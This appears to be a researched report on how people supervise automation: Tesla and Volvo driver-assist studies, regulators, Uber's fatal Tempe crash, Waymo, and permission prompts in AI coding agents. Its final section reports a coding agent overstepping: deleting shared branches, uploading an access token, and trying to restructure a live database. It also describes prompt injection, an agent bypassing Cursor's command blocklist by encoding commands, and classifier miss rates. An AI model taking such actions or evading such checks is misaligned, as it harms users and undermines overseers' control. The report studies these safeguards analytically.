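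IIHS first announced that drivers had become more than twice as likely to disengage, then found errors in the coding of the video. In its correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), it raised this to more than three times and added that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. The figure of 17 appears to use the wrong baseline. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same ten drivers, reports that the odds of driving with both hands off in the last two weeks were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. Compared with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, they were 9.55 times as high.

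Even the correct figures are less precise than they sound. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4 figure runs from 3.4 to 88. With Pilot Assist on, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. But the ten drivers together used the system for only about an hour of the analysed driving in the second fortnight, so the 6.2% is roughly four minutes of film.

*Rinse and repeat* also added two groups, for a total of 29 drivers and 8,620 miles of highway driving. The table shows the share of time each group spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

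| Group | Drivers | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original drivers) | 10 | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 10 | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 9 | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Group B partly repeated the pattern. The odds that its drivers were distracted while using Pilot Assist were 4.4 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, but the drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel. Group A's increase in distraction was similar, though its confidence interval just included no change. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start and hardly changed. Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves steering to the driver, had smaller and less consistent effects in all three groups.

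Weeks of uneventful driving cannot explain Group C's early distraction. Its members drove on highways far more than the other two groups, and Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that experience of roads where the system works well may have led them to relax sooner. But Volvo had also updated the software twice by then, and the researchers' training for this group emphasised the system's benefits, so the trial cannot separate these explanations.

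The Tesla study shows more clearly how drivers respond to warnings. Mueller and colleagues lent 2020 Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation, 12 of them men, and recorded a month of driving that included 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The cars monitored attention only through the steering wheel. The first warning was a silent message with a flashing blue light, which could last about 15 seconds before the car began to beep. If the driver still did nothing, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

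Drivers set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and stopped 98% of them at the silent first stage. Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage warnings rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated past that stage fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. In the time around first-stage warnings, the share spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Drivers put a hand back about as quickly as before, in under three seconds, but removed it about a second sooner once the warning stopped.

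These drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something unpleasant. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people will do exactly what a system trains them to do, including nudging the wheel every few seconds. The stronger penalties did work on most people. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and only one lockout came in the final week.

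The study covered only fourteen drivers, who were still getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. The researchers analysed behaviour only in the seconds around warnings, so they couldn't say how attentive drivers were over a whole trip, and they didn't measure crashes. Even so, the results make it hard to treat a touch on the wheel as proof of supervision.

### The regulator's review and the 2023 recall

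NHTSA began a new investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half because another driver had caused them or the records lacked enough detail. It found that in 211 of the remaining 467, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough detail to tell, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

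The review shows that drivers often failed to supervise, and NHTSA concluded that Tesla's weak checks on attention did not suit a system that let drivers do so much. Because the review counted crashes but not the miles driven safely, it doesn't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than manual driving.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks for drivers using Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and introduced one-week suspensions from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Tesla did not accept the analysis of the regulator, NHTSA, but agreed to the recall. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the remedy was adequate, because crashes had continued and drivers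 could undo part of the update.

Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reported that while that investigation was under way, Musk agreed with a Twitter user who wanted to end the hands-on-wheel reminders for anyone with more than 10,000 miles on FSD. In July 2023 NHTSA demanded information about a hidden setting that switched the reminders off altogether. Mileage is weak evidence that a driver needs fewer reminders, because 10,000 miles without a crash show mainly that the driver is familiar with the system, and the IIHS trials suggest that familiar drivers may pay less attention.

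### From hands on the wheel to phones

In mid-2024 Tesla made the camera the main check on FSD drivers. As long as it could see their eyes, they no longer had to keep turning the wheel slightly to show that they were holding it. This was partly an improvement, since safety researchers had long asked carmakers to monitor drivers' eyes. But Tesla could have required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel as well, and it chose not to.

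Musk then questioned whether drivers needed to keep watching the road. In November 2025 he told shareholders that the company was almost ready to let people text while FSD drove, and a month later he said on X that the latest version allowed it, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel, and Tesla's written instructions still required drivers to pay attention. The chief executive had weakened the promise in practice with a remark that no published test results supported. By September 2026, a member of Congress was asking NHTSA to deal with misuse of both Autopilot and FSD, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

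Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitor in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026, Musk announced rides with no monitor on board. Tesla had not published a standard that the cars had to meet before it removed the monitor, and it had asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential.

### Tesla's case for fewer warnings

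Musk argues that too many warnings make driving less safe. He has said that people switch FSD off to read a message, steer with a knee while reading, and then switch it back on. This is plausible, and some of Tesla's warnings were plainly unnecessary. In the first week of the IIHS study, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when about 80% of the warnings began. By the fourth week this had fallen to 43%, so a larger share of the warnings was justified. In the survey behind IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, some people called attention reminders annoying, but the vast majority of those who had received them found them helpful.

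Tesla also says that supervised automation is safer than manual driving. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. The US average is a poor comparison because it covers older cars and all kinds of road, and it includes minor crashes, while Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed.

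Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven without it is fairer, but still skewed, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and take over when conditions get difficult. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, examined Tesla's earlier reports and found that an apparent 43% reduction in crashes shrank to 10% after he adjusted for road type. Adjusting for drivers' ages could have changed the result again. IIHS (2024) reported little sign that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars prevented crashes, though those systems were older and simpler than FSD.

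Tesla's comparison would not justify texting even if it were done perfectly, because it measures the car and the supervising driver together. If a driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, FSD's record improves. In 2019 Musk argued that monitoring the driver makes sense only until the system becomes much more reliable than a person, after which human intervention could do more harm than good. That may be right, but to show that FSD has reached that point, Tesla would need figures for how often the car would have crashed if nobody had intervened.

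Crash reports can also make automation seem more responsible than it was. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that NHTSA was examining a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The investigation was one of nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. The following month, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

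### Hands-free systems from GM and Ford

GM's Super Cruise, introduced in 2017, and Ford's BlueCruise, introduced in 2021, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera monitors their face. In traffic tests by the US motoring organisation AAA (2025), drivers had to intervene three times as often with hands-on systems as with hands-off ones. The hands-off systems still prompted drivers to take the wheel about every 15 minutes. Fewer interventions are a sign of better automation, but they also leave the driver with less to do.

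In 2024 IIHS tested how well 14 systems, including Tesla's, GM's and Ford's, prevented misuse. Its engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and, in hands-free cars, held a phone-sized foam block. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, no system met every driver-monitoring requirement. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) listed systems from all three companies among those rated poor overall.

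Cars also differ in how they respond when the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that BlueCruise stays on when a driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car. According to Teslarati, Mueller suggested that switching the system off whenever drivers steer may discourage them from intervening. If so, a carmaker could keep drivers more involved without giving them more warnings.

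Camera monitoring has not solved the problem of over-reliance. On 31 March 2026 the NTSB concluded that over-reliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes in the United States. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, notes in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that the system involved was BlueCruise.

### Approval in Europe

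European regulators check driver-assistance systems before carmakers can sell them, while US carmakers certify their own and NHTSA intervenes afterwards. The older UN rule on steering systems requires a car with lane centring to warn a driver who has had both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds. UN Regulation 171, which covers newer assistance systems, puts more weight on whether the driver is watching the road. It requires measures against over-reliance, including visual, audible and tactile warnings, and obliges carmakers to report safety-critical incidents (Electrek, 2026).

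The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD under this regulation on 10 April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over immediately. Sensors check their eyes and whether their hands are available, and the system is disabled for a time if they are persistently inattentive. The Finnish regulator Traficom said FSD differs from systems already on the market mainly because drivers don't have to participate physically at all times, although carmakers could already get approval for hands-off driving on motorways.

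RDW asked for much more evidence than Tesla has published in the United States. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of its own testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD. RDW compared FSD with recent Teslas driven without it, which avoids the weakness of comparing new cars with the average car. It also made Tesla report every month instead of once a year. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW called "relevant incidents", though that distance is too short to conclude much about deaths.

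RDW has not published the underlying data, citing commercial confidentiality, and it has softened its description of the results. When it announced the approval, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring. After a parliamentary debate in June, it called the system "at least as safe as" the others. Neither statement compares FSD with an attentive person driving manually.

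ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked RDW how it had assessed over-reliance after days, weeks and months of use, and how the car responds when a driver is holding a phone. Eighteen months of testing can show how a system drives, but it can show how ordinary owners will supervise the system only if testers follow them for long enough. ETSC also asked whether RDW had considered two open NHTSA investigations, one into FSD running red lights and breaking other traffic laws, and one into whether it detects when glare or poor visibility impairs its cameras.

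Tesla dropped the name Full Self-Driving in Europe over regulators' concerns and now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving there. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the car can exceed a speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Until then, a driver supervising the car correctly might have had to stop it from breaking the law.

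*EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by late November nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands in approving the system. Finland did so on 11 November, and Germany's transport minister has backed approval across the EU. EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. On 3 December, *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Musk expected EU-wide approval that month.

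Approval across the EU would also raise the question of who checks that drivers keep supervising. According to ETSC, RDW told a meeting on 1 July that if a situation arose in another country that had adopted its approval, it would contact that country's authorities to discuss it. Europe has no independent body like the NTSB to investigate crashes involving systems that drivers must supervise and publish its findings. ETSC wants one, arguing that a software fault in one car affects every other car running the same version.

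## Safety drivers at Google, Uber and Waymo

A safety driver is an employee who sits in a self-driving test car to take over if it errs. A company can train, film and dismiss its safety drivers, which Tesla cannot do with its customers, so they ought to supervise better than ordinary owners. But people in both Google's and Uber's cars watched the road badly. Google responded by giving up on designs that rely on a person taking over. Uber instead cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and about five months later one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, eventually removed the driver. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

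### Google's commuters

In autumn 2012 Google lent Lexus cars to employee volunteers from outside its self-driving team, who drove to the freeway on their way to work, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Matousek, in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system similar to Tesla's*, adds that Google threatened to take the system away from anyone who broke the rules. Vanian (2016), in *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars*, reports that 140 employees tested the company's cars.

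The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but within weeks some had stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop so he could charge his phone. Videos from 2013 showed others putting on makeup, using their phones and napping at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company had dropped the feature a couple of days after the nap.

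Google had looked for ways to keep drivers engaged, but it doubted that they could take over in time. It cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel about 1,600 feet. Krafcik added that drivers who had stopped paying attention no longer understood what was happening around them, and that a better system would only make people trust it more.

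The decision meant giving up highway automation, which Google had seen as a quick way to get a product on the market. But it also had a commercial attraction, because people without a licence cannot use a car that needs a driver. Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, told the Senate that the company wanted to serve them.

Google's accounts of the trial include memorable examples but no count of how many volunteers misbehaved, or how often. The trial was still good evidence that a signed promise and a camera do not guarantee attention. Google did not treat it as evidence that a car could operate without a person, which it was not. In March 2016, three years after the decision, all 56 cars in its fleet still had test drivers.

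### Uber's change from two operators to one

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber called this an operational decision that let it run more test cars. It also said a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for the driver to do alone. The driver now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and neither of Uber's reasons was evidence that one person would watch the road as well as two.

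Uber's driving record was also too short to show whether its cars were as safe as human drivers. By March 2018 they had driven one 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. When cars cover a given distance without a death, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three deaths per that distance. Even with no deaths in 560,000 miles, the true rate could therefore have been as high as one death per 187,000 miles. US drivers average roughly one death per 85 million miles.

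Uber required its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and using a phone was grounds for dismissal. But supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras inside the cars, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. Because the checks were so infrequent, supervisors probably missed other cases.

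### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The operator had completed the test loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on the next lap.

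| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects an object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent but holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between labeling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict where she was going.

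Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms and the operator would have a chance to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

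The arrangement therefore depended on an attentive operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. About 19 minutes earlier, the car's actual operator had taken control within three seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging. She could respond to an alert, but in the crash it came too late to help. An operator who has learned to expect alerts may stop watching for problems the system misses.

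The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. This reasonably explains why she felt safe looking away, but she also knowingly broke a rule by streaming a show. Uber had the means to detect this and had already caught others doing much the same.

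A second operator, whose main job was to look at a laptop, might not have seen Herzberg. But few drivers would watch television for 40 minutes beside a colleague who relied on them to watch the road. The NTSB similarly described the second operator as both another pair of eyes and a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

### What Uber restored

Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend the company's permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift and set up a separate safety department.

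Engineers removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. They changed the frequency of Uber's radars to avoid the interference, and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. They solved both problems within nine months, which suggests that Uber could have done so before the crash. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

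### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo took much longer to reduce the number of staff in its cars. It launched a ride-hailing service in Arizona in 2018 with backup drivers behind the wheel, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. By February 2026 it was operating in six metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), described to the Senate in *Written Testimony* how the company decides that its cars are ready. Twelve teams assess the system by different methods, including simulation, closed-course tests and driving on real roads, and compare the results with acceptance criteria. A committee of senior managers reviews their reports. A board made up of Peña, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives makes the final decision. The board must also approve new software, larger fleets and new service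 areas.

Waymo also prepares a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme and found that it followed industry standards, but this does not establish that the cars are safe enough. Waymo's process requires evidence before it goes ahead, but the company sets the criteria and judges whether it has met them. Peña's testimony did not include the criteria.

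Waymo has much stronger evidence from the road than Uber had. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

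Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same cities, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Many injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo assumes that 32% are missing and raises the human injury rate to match. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, without any correction for unreported crashes.

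The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169.

Insurance researchers have also found a lower crash rate, though the difference was smaller. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover later years and a more serious type of crash.

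Unlike Tesla's statistics, these figures measure the machine alone, because nobody is at the wheel. But analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence, since human drivers at the US average would cause only about three in 271 million miles. Waymo could collect this evidence only after removing the driver, so the first passengers to ride without one relied on tests and the company's judgment.

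### California's freeway ban

The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who said the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. According to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, updated how they recognise construction zones and choose routes, and returned to freeways after two months.

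After the update, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure on 5 November, on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The DMV blamed "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

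The restriction covers both commercial rides and driverless tests (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then also stopped freeway rides outside California, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo said it would continue testing with "trained autonomous specialists" (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). If these specialists sit behind the wheel, Waymo is again using safety drivers on freeways.

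A regulator can therefore restrict autonomous driving after allowing it, and the DMV did so here within a week of the Route 101 incident, before anyone was hurt. It is less clear whether the ban makes people safer. Workers in a closed lane are safer without a robotaxi driving through it, but some passengers will now make the same trips with human drivers, and Waymo's published comparison does not show which is safer on a freeway. The DMV had good reason to act without knowing this, because the cars had repeated a known and dangerous mistake after Waymo had tried to fix it.

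### Why the companies acted differently

Google and Uber both filmed the people in their driver's seats, but only Google took the videos as evidence that its design was wrong. Uber treated phone use as a matter of individual discipline. Their commercial positions made these choices easier. Google was abandoning a product it had not yet sold and could pursue a larger market instead. Uber wanted more cars on the road, and a second operator in each car made that more expensive.

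Liability does not seem to have driven either decision. Neither Google's 2015 account nor Urmson's testimony gives it as a reason for abandoning the highway system. After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A safety driver can take much of the blame for a system that a company designed badly, which gives the company less reason to ask whether anyone could supervise the system well. Waymo has no safety driver to blame in cars designed to run with an empty front seat.

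Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state bodies had collected no safety information from developers. Arizona intervened only after a death. California, which had issued Waymo permits that it could restrict, acted after near misses.

California's task was also fairly easy because Waymo owns its cars. The company could take them all off the freeway at once and keep earning money on city streets. Regulators would find it harder to withdraw a feature from millions of private owners who had paid for it. In July, Waymo ended a self-imposed pause, and within four months its cars made the same kind of mistake again. This time, it cannot return driverless cars to California's freeways until the DMV agrees.

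## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that works directly on a programmer's computer, where it reads and changes a project's files, runs commands and tries again when something fails. When Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in 2025, users had to approve almost every change. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this approval, by default, with a classifier, a second AI model that checks actions before they run. Anthropic published far more evidence for this change than Uber did when it removed the second person from its test cars, but most of that evidence compares the classifier with users who had largely stopped reading the prompts.

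### Why the agent asked first

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions, sometimes more than 100. According to a model's classification of the transcripts, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which command to run. Permission prompts concern the second kind of decision, which users mostly left to the agent.

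Those decisions can still do damage. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* explains that Claude Code can delete files and push code to GitHub, where many teams keep their shared work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of cases in which the agent went too far. The agent deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. An outsider can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

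Claude Code at first required a person to approve every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system), a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". The drawback was that users could not give the agent a large task and leave it to work unattended.

### Ways around the prompts

Users could reduce the number of prompts in several ways. They could write an allow-rule, which lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt. They could choose "Yes, don't ask again" on the prompt itself, an option that Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documents. Or they could start the agent in bypass mode, which removes nearly all prompts. Anthropic named the setting for this mode "dangerously skip permissions" and advised using it only in an isolated environment.

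An allow-rule can permit much more than it appears to. A rule that allows Python lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the people who used the agent from a terminal had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools that amounted to nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

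The main settings now differ as follows, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

| Mode | What happens before the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves most file changes, shell commands and network requests |
| Accept edits | The agent changes and deletes files in the project freely; the user approves most other commands |
| Plan | The agent may explore but not edit until the user approves a written plan |
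| Auto | A classifier reviews riskier actions and blocks those it judges unsafe |
| Bypass | Almost nothing needs approval |

Well before Anthropic changed the default, users had in practice weakened the commitment to ask before each command by using settings that Anthropic supplied.

### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option on its Team plan. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review and undo them later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier.

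In the March design, the classifier first made a quick yes-or-no decision that leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, a second pass reasoned about it at more length and made the final decision. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not persuade it to approve an action. A separate program looked for hidden instructions in what the agent read.

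When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. If Anthropic's server tries to review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses to run it.

With the second pass, Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in return for far fewer interruptions. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the share that the system missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

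In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who checked every action carefully.

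### From an option to the default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October it said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Runs with no person at the keyboard and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

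People can switch back, and those who had already chosen another default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to change. But Anthropic has also made manual mode easier to leave. When the agent asks to run a shell command, the prompt can now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user who is tired of prompts can approve the command and end the prompts with one keystroke.

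The October step went further than the published evidence, since Anthropic notes that the data in its announcement are only for Claude Code. Software is unusually easy to supervise because a developer can test the result and restore an earlier version. Neither safeguard helps much if an agent sends the wrong message to a customer. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, which is sensible, but it did not publish comparable results for the other apps.

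### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex relied earlier on limiting what the agent could reach. The command-line version, released in April 2025, asked by default before making edits or running commands. Its most autonomous setting confined the agent to the project's folder and cut off the network. OpenAI later made a similar arrangement standard, letting Codex work freely inside the project but requiring approval to leave it or go online. This restriction, called a sandbox, works equally well however many commands the agent has run.

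Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, let users set the agent to run commands automatically, except for any they had listed as forbidden. In July 2025 security researchers showed that an agent could bypass the list, for example by encoding a forbidden command. Cursor dropped the list and told users to list permitted commands instead. Later that year it began running commands in a sandbox by default on Macs. All three companies have cut back on approvals and replaced them with different safeguards.

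Codex also has an Auto-review mode, its counterpart to Claude Code's auto mode, and a Full Access mode with fewer restrictions. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on both agents in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access.

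These results are better evidence that Claude resists attacks than that the classifier stops them. Even in bypass mode, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which left the classifier little to stop. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections in both companies' browser products, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures. In a separate test by the British firm Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of the firm's synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

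### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of its turns (a turn is the work it does before it next stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

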